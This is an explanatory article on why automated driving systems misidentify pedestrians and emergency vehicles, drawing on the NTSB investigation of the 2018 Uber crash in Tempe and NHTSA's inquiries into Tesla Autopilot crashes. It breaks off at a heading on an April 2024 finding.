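# Why self-driving cars misidentify police vehicles, emergency vehicles and pedestrians

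## How a driving system identifies what is around it

A self-driving car steers and brakes according to a list of nearby objects, which software rebuilds many times a second from raw sensor signals. The sensors and this software make up the perception system, which must work out each object's position, speed and class (what kind of object it is). If the list is wrong, the car can drive into something even when every part works as intended. Cars under computer control have hit parked fire engines and driven into police scenes. In the United States, one car in 2018 and another in 2023 failed to register that the object in front of it, or underneath it, was a person. Many such encounters belong to the "long tail", situations that are each rare in the software's training data but together common on the road. Two US agencies look into these crashes. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration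 (NHTSA) investigates vehicle defects and oversees recalls, while the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes but cannot regulate.

If a person steps off the kerb from behind a parked van 25 metres ahead of a car travelling at 50 km/h, the driving system has about 0.8 seconds to detect the person, decide to brake and apply the brakes if the car is to stop in time. The car covers about 14 metres every second. Braking firmly, at 7 metres per second squared, it needs roughly 14 metres to stop, which leaves 11 metres to travel before braking must begin.

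### Sensors

A camera records colour, texture and shape, which distinguish a person from a post and a red light from a green one. Cameras work poorly in the dark and in glare. Their images also lack depth information (*Testing the Fault-Tolerance of Multi-Sensor Fusion Perception in Autonomous Driving Systems*, 2025), so software that uses only a camera has to estimate how far away a person is.

Lidar measures that distance directly by firing laser pulses and timing their return. This produces a point cloud, a set of points in three dimensions that traces the person's outline by day or night but without colour. Radar works similarly with radio waves and measures speed very well. Its points are sparser than lidar's and describe contours poorly, according to *A Survey of Multi-sensor Fusion Perception for Embodied AI* (2025), so radar is poor at identifying objects.

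Weather changes how the sensors rank. *Integrating Multi-Modal Sensors* (Wei, Qin and colleagues, 2025) rates cameras poor in both rain and fog, lidar medium in rain and poor in fog, and radar high in both. For night driving, it rates lidar and radar high and cameras medium.

Self-driving cars carry multiple sensors. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) describes a test car, run by the ride-hailing company Uber, that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. The car had one lidar with a range of over 100 metres, eight radars and eleven cameras. The radars alternated between a narrow scan reaching 180 metres and a wider one reaching 65. Waymo (2026), which began as Google's self-driving project, claims that its newest cameras keep detail in deep shadow even under the direct glare of emergency lights, and that its redesigned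 lidar avoids distortion near highly reflective signs. Its cars also carry microphones that pick up sirens. Waymo gives no test results for these claims, but they are a fair guide to the conditions that cause sensors trouble.

Software then merges the signals, a step known as sensor fusion. It can combine the raw data, combine features extracted from each sensor's data, or process each sensor's data separately and then reconcile the results. In an example from Waymo (2021), a camera detects a stop sign, but lidar data show that it is a reflection in a shop window or an advertisement on the back of a bus. Not every maker uses all three sensors. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes Tesla's robotaxis as relying on cameras alone, a choice that other developers dispute.

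### Detection and the confidence threshold

An object detector is a model that draws a box around each candidate object in an image and assigns it a class and a confidence score from 0 to 1. It often draws several overlapping boxes around one person, so a clean-up step removes the duplicates. The software then discards every detection that scores below a set threshold.

Suppose that the street with the parked van contains four people, and that the detector marks six candidates as pedestrians. The scores are invented.

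| What the detector marked | Is it a person? | Confidence score |
|---|---|---|
| Woman walking on the pavement | Yes | 0.93 |
| Man waiting at a crossing | Yes | 0.78 |
| Figure on a bus-shelter poster | No | 0.61 |
| Person stepping out from behind the van | Yes | 0.44 |
| Litter bin | No | 0.35 |
| Child far down the street | Yes | 0.22 |

With the threshold at 0.7, the detector reports two of the four people and raises no false alarm. At 0.4, it also reports the person by the van, but it mistakes the poster for a person. At 0.2, it finds all four people but reports the bin as well. No threshold finds all four people without a false alarm, because the poster scores higher than the person stepping into the road. Real detectors make this kind of mistake too. *Fairness in Autonomous Driving* (2024) reports false pedestrians with scores as high as 0.8.

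Engineers describe the trade-off with two fractions. Recall is the share of real objects that the detector finds, and precision is the share of its reports that correspond to real objects. At 0.4 in the example, both are three out of four. Maximizing recall minimizes missed objects, but *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) found that precision then typically falls to zero. A car that acted on such reports would keep braking needlessly, which is itself dangerous. When the evaluation weighted objects by how much they mattered to safety, some configurations had precision above 0.8 at high recall.

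Feifel, Franke and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Evaluation of Deep Neural Networks for Pedestrian Detection*, measured the trade-off between missed pedestrians and false detections close to a car. They trained 44 detectors and tested them on street photographs containing 348 clearly visible people within about 22 metres, the distance they calculated for an emergency stop from 30 km/h. Seven detectors still missed one of these people with the threshold as low as 0.01. The team also set each detector's threshold at the highest value that kept such misses to a minimum. Even the best result then included an average of 0.48 "ghost detections" per image, which are detections unrelated to any real person.

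The paper has a 2022 copyright date, and newer detectors may well do better. Its results are also based on single images, whereas a moving car gets another image a fraction of a second later. The paper leaves open how far later images make up for a missed detection.

### Tracking, class and prediction

A single detection gives an object's position but not its movement, so software called a tracker links detections of the same object over time and estimates its path. If the person by the van is 15 centimetres nearer the lane in each image, and images arrive ten times a second, the tracker can estimate a walking speed of 1.5 metres per second towards the car's path. It needs at least two images to do so, and usually more for a steady estimate, so tracking takes up part of the 0.8 seconds. Trackers can also keep account of an object while it is hidden. Waymo's software, for instance, keeps a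 vehicle in its calculations after a truck has blocked the sensors' view of it.

The system next predicts how each object will move, and the prediction depends heavily on the object's class. A pedestrian can turn within a step and cross the road, a bicycle in a lane will probably continue along it, and a parked car will probably stay where it is. Waymo says its software predicts many possible paths for each road user, with different patterns of movement for cars, cyclists and pedestrians.

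According to the NTSB, the Uber test car used more explicit rules. Its software sorted objects into vehicles, pedestrians, bicyclists and "other". It generally assumed that a vehicle in a traffic lane would travel in the direction of that lane, and it could assume the same of a bicycle. It assumed no goal for an "other" object, treated its position as fixed, and disregarded it unless it lay directly in the car's path. It also assumed no goal for pedestrians away from a crosswalk, but it could use their measured speed to predict that they would cross, as long as it kept classifying them as pedestrians.

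Under rules like these, the system could treat the person beside the van in three different ways, depending on how it classifies them, even if they stand in the same place. If it classifies them as a pedestrian, it expects that they may cross in front of the car. If it classifies them as a bicyclist, it expects them to ride along the lane. If it classifies them as an unknown object just outside the car's path, it does not treat them as an obstacle.

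An object's class also determines how the law requires the car to respond to it. A police car with its lights on has the size and shape of an ordinary car and may move like one, but drivers may have to give way to it, pull over or stay out of a road it has closed. The four classes in the Uber system did not distinguish police cars from other vehicles. *Towards Establishing Systematic Classification Requirements for Automated Driving* (2023) derived the classes a car needs from a legal text and found only limited agreement with the categories in standard research datasets. A detector trained and tested on such a dataset may score well without learning a distinction that the law makes.

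The last piece of software is the planner, which uses the output of perception and prediction to choose the car's path and speed. It should choose to brake for the person by the van, and the control system then applies the brakes. Some designs also check the planned path. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) describes a separate safety system that tests every proposed path against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

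### Where the process fails

A missed detection occurs when an object is present but the system does not report it. With the threshold at 0.5, the person by the van is a missed detection. The camera recorded the person and the detector marked them, but their score of 0.44 was below the threshold, so the planner received data showing an empty road.

Misclassification means that the system detects an object but gives it the wrong class. For example, the detector may label a road worker crouching over a manhole as a traffic cone. The system still records his position correctly, and the car may steer around him. But the software predicts that he will stay still, as a cone would, when he may stand up and walk.

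A driving system misreads a scene when it detects the objects, and perhaps classifies them all correctly, but does not work out what they mean together. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives the example of a vehicle on fire ahead with a clear lane beside it. An accurate list of objects would show room to pass, but a sensible driver would turn round. A police officer directing traffic by hand after a collision poses a similar problem. For these scenes Waymo uses a vision-language model, an AI model trained on both images and text. Waymo says such models are too slow to control a car in real time and poor at judging space, so the model supplies hints to faster software.

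A fourth kind of failure occurs outside perception, when the system identifies its surroundings correctly but makes the wrong decision. When the Uber system detected an emergency, it was designed to delay braking for one second while the software checked the hazard or the human operator took over. Uber had added the delay because it was worried about false alarms. If the car approaching the van had worked this way, the one-second delay would have exceeded the 0.8 seconds available. Even if the car had perceived the person instantly and braked firmly after the delay, it would have hit them at about 22 km/h.

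These failures can look identical to a bystander because in each one the car doesn't stop for something it should have. Telling them apart requires a log of the software's output at each moment, or an experiment that feeds known images to a detector. Without either, a claim that a car "did not see" a fire engine is an inference from its behaviour.

Some newer designs make the failures harder to separate. They replace the chain of distinct programs with one neural network, trained to turn sensor input into a driving path or steering commands, an approach known as end-to-end driving. Tesla adopted it in 2024 with version 12 of its Full Self-Driving software, and Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) names Wayve and Waabi among the other companies using it. Waymo objects that it is hard to find out how a pure end-to-end system reaches its decisions, though it has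 a commercial interest in saying so, and Axios considers the debate unsettled. The two designs differ less than the name "end-to-end" suggests. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that end-to-end systems keep a good deal of internal structure, which they learn through training aimed at the final driving behaviour. Waymo's model passes learned signals between its parts but still produces a list of objects that other software can check.

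### Who is driving

The consequences of a perception failure depend on whether a human is supposed to catch it. The industry grades automation from 0 to 5, and two of these levels matter most here.

Level 2 is driver assistance, in which the system steers and controls speed while a human supervises at all times. PAVE's *Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a public education campaign's handout on the levels of automation, tells users that they are driving whenever these features are on, "even if your feet are off the pedals". Tesla's Autopilot is a Level 2 system. Nebot and Berrio Perez describe a growing group of products, often labelled "L2++", that can handle most of a city journey but leave the driver responsible for watching the road and stepping in at once.

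NHTSA's *Levels of Automation* describes a Level 4 automated driving system, the kind used in robotaxis, as fully responsible for driving within limited service areas, with no human driver needed.

When a Level 2 car hits a parked fire engine, both the system and its driver have failed to respond. Crash records do not show how often other drivers braked after the same perception error. A Level 4 car has no driver to intervene after such an error. Uber's car in Tempe fell between the two. Its makers designed it to drive itself along a mapped route, but during development they relied on an operator behind the wheel to intervene.

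Automatic emergency braking, which stops or slows the car when a collision seems imminent, can be present at any level of automation. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the standard that defines the levels, includes crash avoidance in the driving system's functions from Level 3 up. In a Level 2 car, emergency braking may be a separate feature with its own detector and its own threshold for braking.

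## The Tempe crash of 2018: a pedestrian classified as a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, a self-driving Volvo XC90 heading north on Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, hit and killed Elaine Herzberg, a 49-year-old woman pushing a bicycle across the road. This was the first recorded death of a pedestrian in a collision with a self-driving car. The car belonged to Uber's Advanced Technologies Group, which was developing the company's automated driving system. It had been driving itself for about 19 minutes on a route that Uber's test fleet had already covered about 50,000 times. The road was dry and the street lights were working. Herzberg was crossing about 116 metres south of the nearest crosswalk.

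The NTSB's final report draws on the driving software's log. Uber gave investigators the data and replayed the sensor output for them, and they used this to build a timeline. They could check the car's speed and movements against Volvo's own recorders, but they depended on Uber's data for the software's classifications and predicted paths.

### The timeline

The table follows the NTSB's timeline from the first detection. "Other" was the software's class for an unknown object. The distances at 5.6 and 3.9 seconds are the NTSB's, converted to metres. The rest are estimates from the recorded speeds.

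| Seconds before impact | Distance | Class assigned | Predicted path | What the car did |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 107 m | Vehicle (radar) | None; not in the car's path | Estimated her speed |
| 5.2 | 99 m | Other (lidar) | Static | No response |
| 4.2 | 80 m | Vehicle (lidar) | Static | No response |
| 3.9 | 74 m | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left | No response |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 72 to 52 m | Switched several times between vehicle and other | Switched between static and along the left lane | At 3.6 seconds, planned to slow for a right turn ahead |
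| 2.6 | 50 m | Bicycle (lidar) | Static | No response |
| 2.5 | 48 m | Bicycle | Along the left lane | No response |
| 1.5 | 28 m | Other (lidar) | Static, partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her to the right |
| 1.2 | 22 m | Bicycle (lidar) | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Registered an emergency and began a one-second hold on braking |
| 0.2 | 4 m | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path | Ended the hold, sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown |
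| 0.02 | Under 1 m | – | – | Operator took the wheel, which switched the system off |
| 0 | 0 m | – | – | Hit her at about 39 mph |

The car slowed from nearly 45 mph (72 km/h) to 39 mph before it hit the woman. According to its log, it had begun slowing for a turn at the next junction. The software planned a slowdown in response to her only in the last 0.2 seconds, and the data do not show whether that slowdown took effect before the operator grabbed the wheel.

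Fortune (2018), reporting on the NTSB's preliminary findings, listed the classifications as unknown object, vehicle and then bicycle, and said the system determined 1.3 seconds before impact that emergency braking was needed. The NTSB's final report puts radar's detection of a "vehicle" first and changes the time to 1.2 seconds. The earlier order may have come from the lidar classifications alone, which it matches.

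### How much time the car had

The car detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact. At 43 mph, or about 19 metres per second, a car covers roughly 107 metres in that time. Braking at 7 metres per second squared, the hardest braking Uber allowed its software, would have stopped the car in about 26 metres, roughly a quarter of that distance.

In practice the margin was smaller, because Uber also limited how quickly braking could increase, to 5 metres per second cubed. The software therefore needed 1.4 seconds to reach full braking, which lengthens the stopping distance to roughly 40 metres. By this estimate, the car could have started braking as late as a little over two seconds before impact and still stopped within its own limits. At that moment the software had classified Herzberg as a bicycle and predicted that she would travel along the next lane.

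The system detected the pedestrian but misclassified her. Radar and lidar both picked her up early, and the system kept tracking an object in her position until the crash. It reported no sensor faults. During the three seconds or more when the car could have stopped, the software did not settle on what she was or where she was going.

### Lost tracking history

Uber's software predicted an object's path from the goal associated with its class and from its tracking history, the series of positions where the sensors had already detected it.

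Whenever the software changed an object's class, it stopped using the earlier positions and treated the object as new. With only one position, it could not calculate a direction or speed. At 5.2 seconds, for example, lidar detected an "other" object with no history and no goal, so the software predicted that it would stay still. A second later the software reclassified the object as a vehicle, again with no history, and predicted no movement. It then switched between the two classes several times in about a second, discarding the accumulated history each time.

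The NTSB's lane widths and Herzberg's position at first detection suggest that she walked about nine metres across the road in 5.6 seconds, or roughly 1.6 metres per second. A tracker that had kept her earlier positions could have measured this sideways movement however the system classified her.

The lost tracking history explains only part of the error. From 2.6 to 1.5 seconds before impact, the software kept classifying the pedestrian as a bicycle, and it had a tracking history for most of that time. She was walking steadily towards the car's lane, but the software kept predicting that she would travel along the lane to the left. The most likely reason is that it could assign a bicycle in a lane the goal of riding with the traffic. The car's last chance to stop within its limits passed during this period.

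At 1.5 seconds before impact, the software classified the object as "other" again and predicted that it would stay still, partly in the car's lane. The software planned to steer right, around the object, but Herzberg was walking from left to right. By 1.2 seconds before impact, she had moved far enough that the plan no longer worked. The software then classified her as a bicycle fully in the car's path and registered an emergency for the first time.

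### A pedestrian where the software expected none

Even if the software had classified Herzberg as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path badly. Unless a pedestrian was near a crosswalk, the software did not assign them the goal of crossing and could use only their measured speed to predict their path.

Uber knew that people crossed roads away from crosswalks. It trained its operators on a closed course with motorised dummies, in scenarios that included such crossings. The operator in the crash and her colleagues told investigators that they routinely encountered pedestrians crossing this way while testing. The NTSB concluded that Uber should have anticipated the risk and had not managed it adequately.

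The NTSB does not fully explain why the software never classified the woman as a pedestrian. At one point its report attributes this to the lack of a crosswalk, but its description of the software links crosswalks to a pedestrian's predicted goal, not to the choice of class. Its later analysis says only that identifying objects is difficult for any automated system. The bicycle at her side may have caused the error by changing her outline, but this is a guess, because the NTSB reports no test of the same software on a person without a bicycle.

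The cameras seem to have contributed little, since every classification in the timeline came from radar or lidar. In the recording from the driving system's forward camera, Herzberg becomes visible only about two seconds before impact. Investigators who visited the site at the same hour found visibility considerably better than in the video from a separate dashboard camera, so that video is a poor guide to what a person could have seen.

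### Braking held back

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder, or increasing the braking faster, than its limits allowed. It then began a one-second delay, which Uber had added because of false alarms and called "action suppression". The car did not warn the operator when the delay began.

After the delay, the software braked as hard as its limits allowed if the car could still avoid the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and began to slow the car gradually. Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe. In Tempe, the delay ended 0.2 seconds before impact, when the car was about four metres from Herzberg.

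A simple calculation suggests that if the car had begun braking at 7 metres per second squared as soon as it registered the emergency, instead of waiting one second, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 17 mph. But Uber also limited how quickly the braking could build up, so the car would probably still have been travelling at 30 to 35 mph. Removing the delay alone would therefore have reduced the impact speed only modestly. The car lost far more time in the 4.4 seconds before it registered an emergency.

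### The factory braking system

The Volvo came from the factory with its own forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians and cyclists. Both worked when a person drove the car but switched off whenever Uber's system took control.

Uber and Volvo gave investigators two reasons for disabling Volvo's braking system. The two companies' radars used the same frequencies and might have misread each other's signals. The brake module also couldn't decide which command to follow if both systems tried to brake. These were real engineering problems, but Uber had disabled a working safety system without replacing all of its functions. The NTSB found that this increased the risk of testing on public roads.

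Volvo simulated how its system would have responded, using 20 variations of Herzberg's walking speed and angle. The warning would have sounded 2.5 seconds before impact, and the brakes would have come on 1.4 seconds before impact. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. It could miss her without stopping completely, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear.

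These results come from Volvo, the car's manufacturer, and the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Volvo's pedestrian function was also meant for speeds up to 43 mph, and the test car was travelling slightly above that limit 1.4 seconds before impact. However, an independent test supports the results. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, recreated the crash on a closed course with the same model of car, the same speed and a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly before hitting it.

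### The safety operator

The operator was supposed to watch the road with her hands hovering over the wheel and her foot over the brake. According to the NTSB, she spent 34 percent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put her phone. Records from a video service showed that her account was streaming a television show throughout the trip. She looked down about six seconds before impact and looked up about one second before it. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the collision and braked 0.7 seconds after it.

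According to the NTSB, even an attentive driver might have missed Herzberg when radar first detected her, because the car was finishing a curve and drivers in a curve do not usually look far outside their lane. By 3.9 seconds before impact, the road was straight and she had just entered the left lane. An attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice her and begin responding in time to avoid the crash.

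In a police test at the site four days later, an officer driving the same car could see a stand-in for Herzberg 637 feet (194 metres) before the point of impact. The test shows that she was visible, but a driver at normal speed might not have noticed her from that far away, since the officer was driving at only 5 mph and presumably knew what to look for.

Investigators attributed the operator's distraction to "automation complacency", the tendency of people to stop watching a system that rarely fails. She had completed the same route 73 times in autonomous mode. About five months before the crash, Uber had reduced the number of people in each test car from two to one, which made lapses more likely to go unnoticed. It also had cameras facing its operators but seldom reviewed the recordings. It still caught 18 operators breaking its ban on phones between April 2017 and February 2018. It dismissed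 nine and retrained the rest.

The operator, Rafaela Vasquez, was charged with negligent homicide. Billeaud and Snow (2023), in *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*, report that she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment and received three years of supervised probation. According to Fox News, her lawyers disputed part of the account of her distraction, saying in court that while the television show played, she had been looking at a messaging app that Uber's employees used.

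### Probable cause and recommendations

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system. It said that Uber's weak risk assessment, poor supervision of operators and lack of measures against their complacency contributed to the crash, and that all three resulted from an inadequate safety culture. Uber's self-driving division had no dedicated safety manager and no formal safety plan. The NTSB also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

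The NTSB left the software's errors out of its statement of probable cause, although the report's findings cover them in detail. It expected an experimental system to make mistakes, so it judged Uber mainly on the safeguards around that system. The same reasoning would be hard to apply to a robotaxi with no operator to serve as a safeguard.

Most of the recommendations called for outside checks on test programmes before they use public roads. The NTSB asked NHTSA to require safety self-assessments from companies testing automated vehicles, and to evaluate them. These reports were voluntary at the time, and 16 companies had submitted one, while California alone had given testing permits to 62. The NTSB also asked Arizona to make companies apply for permission to test and to have a group of experts review each application. It asked the national association of motor vehicle administrators to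 encourage other states to do the same. *2021 Comments to NHTSA Framework for ADS Safety ANPRM* (2021), the NTSB's response to NHTSA's early work on rules for automated driving, shows that the NTSB was still seeking such a requirement more than a year later.

### Uber's changes and the end of the programme

Uber stopped all its public-road tests the day after the crash. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state a week later, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May 2018.

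Uber then changed the parts of the software that had failed. The new version kept an object's tracking history when its class changed, and it could predict that a pedestrian would cross outside a crosswalk. Uber removed the one-second delay and allowed the car to brake hard even when braking could only reduce the force of a collision. It raised the limit on how quickly braking could build up from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. It also moved its own radars to a different frequency so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on.

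Uber ran a September 2018 version of the software on a simulation of the crash and reported that it classified Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact, and predicted that she would cross the car's path. The simulated car began braking more than four seconds before the original impact and avoided her.

This evidence is limited because Uber ran the test itself, on a crash its engineers had already studied. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a factual document from the same investigation, notes that the new version contained other changes. The simulation therefore cannot show which change made the difference, or whether the software would have coped with a different pedestrian.

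Uber also said that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. But by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph, down from a maximum of 45 mph in Tempe. When it returned to public roads on 20 December 2018, it drove a one-mile loop near its headquarters in Pittsburgh, with two people in each car.

The NTSB recommended that Uber finish building a formal safety management system, which the company expected to take until 2024. But in December 2020, Uber agreed to sell its self-driving division to Aurora Innovation, a self-driving vehicle developer that now concentrates on trucks, and took a stake in Aurora as part of the deal.

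## Tesla Autopilot and parked emergency vehicles

Tesla's Autopilot relies on ordinary owners to do the job of the paid operator in Uber's prototype. It is a Level 2 system that combines Traffic-Aware Cruise Control, which holds a set speed and slows for a vehicle ahead, with Autosteer, which keeps the car in its lane. Between January 2018 and January 2022, Teslas using Autopilot crashed 16 times into vehicles at emergency scenes or into road-maintenance trucks.

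NHTSA opened an investigation, PE21-020, in August 2021. CollisionWeek's *NHTSA Opens Investigation into Tesla AutoPilot* (2021) reported that it covered 11 crashes and about 765,000 cars. In June 2022, NHTSA upgraded the investigation to an engineering analysis, EA22-002, the last stage before it seeks a recall or closes the case. The agency dropped one crash, in Laguna Beach, California, because the struck vehicle was out of traffic with no lights on, and added six others. CBS News' *Tesla cars involved in 16 crashes with emergency vehicles, regulators say* reported 15 injuries and one death in the 16 crashes. By then the investigation covered 830,000 cars, almost every Tesla sold in the United States since the 2014 model year.

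### What NHTSA found in the 16 crashes

All 16 crashes happened on controlled-access highways, which Tesla intended Autosteer for. NHTSA's *Autopilot & First Responder Scenes* (2022) reports that, in the crashes with video, a driver could have seen the scene for an average of 8 seconds before impact. The forward collision warning came on immediately before impact in most of the crashes, and automatic emergency braking intervened in about half. On average, Autopilot stopped controlling the car less than one second before the first impact, and NHTSA does not say why.

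NHTSA's summary gives no speeds, so this example assumes a car travelling at 70 mph, or about 31 metres per second. The car covers 250 metres in 8 seconds, and needs about 70 metres to stop if it brakes at 7 metres per second squared. A driver who saw the scene 8 seconds before impact could therefore wait more than five seconds before braking and still stop in time. One second before impact, the car is 31 metres away, and a driver who took over then and braked instantly would still hit the fire engine at about 52 mph.

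In the 11 crashes with detailed data, no driver took evasive action between five and two seconds before impact. All 11 cars had detected hands on the wheel, and nine showed no reminder to pay attention until the last minute before the crash. Four of those nine showed none at all after the driver last switched Autopilot on. Most of the drivers passed Autopilot's attention check, which relied on detecting their hands on the wheel.

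These figures are more informative about the drivers than about the software. The 8-second figure measures when a person could have seen the scene, not when Autopilot detected it or how it classified the vehicles there. The late warnings mean that the collision-warning function detected an obstacle in most of the crashes, but NHTSA published no record of what the cruise control had detected before that.

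### The Culver City crash

The NTSB investigated the earliest of the 16 crashes and published a timeline. At 8:40 a.m. on 22 January 2018, a fire engine was parked diagonally across the carpool lane of Interstate 405 in Culver City, California, with its emergency lights flashing. Its crew had arrived about 25 minutes earlier to respond to a collision on the other side of the motorway. A 2014 Tesla Model S approached in heavy traffic at about 21 mph, following a large SUV or pickup truck.

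NTSB's *Rear-End Collision Between a Car Operating with Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (2019) uses the car's data to describe the crash. Three to four seconds before impact, the vehicle ahead moved right to go around the fire engine. The Tesla then had no vehicle to follow, so its cruise control accelerated towards the set speed of 80 mph. The car detected a stationary object 0.49 seconds before impact and warned the driver. Automatic emergency braking did not activate, the driver neither braked nor steered, and the car hit the fire engine at 31 mph. The fire engine was empty, and the Tesla driver reported no injuries.

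At 21 mph the Tesla needed only about 6 metres to stop, and it travelled roughly 35 metres in the last three seconds before the crash. It did not detect the fire engine until it was about 7 metres away, and by then it was travelling fast enough to need 12 metres to stop.

This log shows a missed detection, because the system reported no stationary object in the lane until the last half-second. The log does not show the cause, and the NTSB had no data from the camera. The camera may have failed to recognise the fire engine, or the radar may have detected it and the software discarded the signal.

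The driver told investigators that he had been drinking coffee and eating a bagel. Autopilot had been on for 29 minutes of the trip. The car had detected his hands on the wheel for only 78 seconds of that time, and not at all in the last 3 minutes 41 seconds. At that traffic speed, the software waited 10 minutes before issuing a reminder.

The NTSB attributed the crash to the driver's inattention and overreliance on Autopilot, to the system's design, which let him disengage from driving, and to his use of it in ways that went against Tesla's guidance. As in Tempe, the NTSB left the perception failure out of its statement of probable cause, although it described the late detection elsewhere in the report.

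Four months later, another Model S hit a stopped fire truck in Utah, a crash that is not among NHTSA's 16. *Utah Police Docs Add New Detail to Utah Autopilot Crash* (The Truth About Cars, 2018) describes a police report showing that this car also accelerated before it hit the truck, for 3.5 seconds. The driver admitted that her phone had distracted her, and police estimated that the distraction lasted 80 seconds.

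### Why stationary vehicles cause trouble

Radar can pick out a moving car ahead because its speed differs from that of the fixed objects around it. A parked fire engine, a road sign and a bridge all approach at the speed of the car carrying the radar, so the radar can't distinguish them by speed. Height would help, but car radars of that period measured it poorly.

Tesla acknowledged the difficulty in *Upgrading Autopilot* (2016), a company post about its plans for radar. In a passage reproduced in CleanTechnica's *Tesla Autopilot Upgrade Will Make Radar A Primary Control Sensor* (2016), Tesla explained that a sign on a rise, or a bridge where the road dips beneath it, "often looks like a collision course" to the radar. By the time the car is close enough to tell the difference, it is too late to brake.

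A car that braked for every signal from a stationary object would brake for bridges. According to CleanTechnica's *The “False Positive” Conundrum*, manufacturers avoided this by programming their software to ignore stationary objects, including stopped vehicles. The article is a journalist's summary of industry practice and doesn't show what Tesla's software did in a particular crash.

Tesla's post proposed a more selective approach, in which its cars would record the positions of signs, bridges and other stationary objects detected by radar, and compare when the software would have braked with what the driver did. If several cars passed an object safely, the software would add it to a list of harmless ones. This ought to help with fire engines, since one that arrived 25 minutes ago cannot be on the list. Tesla also wrote that radar could now control the car without confirmation from the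 camera. According to Fortune (2016), Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, told reporters that the company was confident the radar would detect "anything metallic or dense" and start braking.

The Model S that did not brake for a fire engine in Culver City was running software from December 2017, more than a year after that post. Tesla told the NTSB that its automatic emergency braking needed the radar and the camera to agree. The NTSB did not examine how this fitted with the company's earlier claims. Requiring both sensors to agree reduces false alarms, as a higher confidence threshold does, but also causes the system to miss real obstacles that only one sensor recognises.

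Distant stationary vehicles are also difficult for a camera, which must estimate distance and closing speed from the image. When a car is travelling at 70 mph, a parked fire engine 250 metres ahead grows only about 14 percent wider in the image over the next second. Between two seconds and one second before impact, its width in the image doubles. The cue that the car is approaching something stationary is therefore weakest when there is most time to act. Tesla also told the NTSB that complex or unusual vehicle shapes can delay or prevent classification. A diagonally parked fire engine may have such a shape, though the NTSB did not test this.

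Another problem is what engineers call a "cut-out", in which the vehicle in front hides the obstacle and then changes lanes, as happened in Culver City. Tesla's manual warned that the cruise control might not brake for stationary vehicles, especially above 50 mph when the vehicle ahead moves out of the way. Volvo's manual for its Pilot Assist system, which CleanTechnica quotes, warned that in a cut-out the system "will ignore the stationary vehicle and instead accelerate to the stored speed".

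Other manufacturers' crash-avoidance systems had similar limits. NHTSA investigated a crash in which a Volkswagen struck a Nissan and concluded that the Volkswagen's system would neither have warned the driver nor braked. The car was travelling too fast for the system to respond to a stationary object. The NTSB noted that several models had performed poorly in tests with stationary vehicles, even when no lead vehicle changed lanes to reveal them.

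Teslas using driver assistance have also braked unnecessarily, a fault known as "phantom braking". NHTSA opened an investigation in 2022 after owners complained, and closed it in July 2026, citing the low demonstrated hazard, according to Reuters' *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking* (2026). The agency had received about 300 complaints when it began. After software updates, the number fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and three in the first half of 2026, according to Mint's *US auto-safety regulator closes Tesla 'phantom braking' probe into 6.95 lakh vehicles* (2026). Complaints are a rough measure, but the fall suggests that Tesla reduced unnecessary braking. It does not show whether the updates made the cars better or worse at stopping for real obstacles.

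### The emergency-light update of 2021

In late September 2021, about six weeks after NHTSA opened its investigation, Tesla sent some of its cars an "Emergency Light Detection Update". The update's stated purpose was to detect flashing emergency lights in low light while Autopilot was on, then alert the driver and change the car's speed, according to the *Los Angeles Times* article "U.S. asks Tesla why it failed to file recall notices" (2021).

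On 12 October, NHTSA wrote to Tesla about the update. NHTSA (2021) reminded the company that US law requires a manufacturer to file a recall notice within five working days of when it knew, or should have known, of a safety defect. According to Transport Topics' *US Regulators Seek Answers From Tesla Over Lack of Recall*, the agency asked which events had prompted the update, which cars had received it and whether Tesla would extend it to the whole fleet. It also asked whether Tesla would file a recall and, if not, on what technical or legal grounds. Philip Koopman, who researches the safety of automated vehicles at Carnegie Mellon University, said NHTSA clearly wanted a recall.

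NHTSA's case page links two recalls to the investigation. One concerns how Tesla's Full Self-Driving software behaved at junctions and responded to speed limits, and the other concerns Autopilot's driver controls. Neither covers the detection of emergency lights.

The update shows that Tesla thought Autopilot's response to flashing lights could be improved, but not that the lights had caused the crashes. Researchers have since tested that possibility in an experiment on object detectors. It is not clear that the update would have helped in Culver City, where the crash happened in daylight. At least one of the 16 crashes NHTSA identified, in Desert Center, California, in January 2022, happened after the update was released, but the agency does not say whether that car had received it.

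### The finding of April 2024

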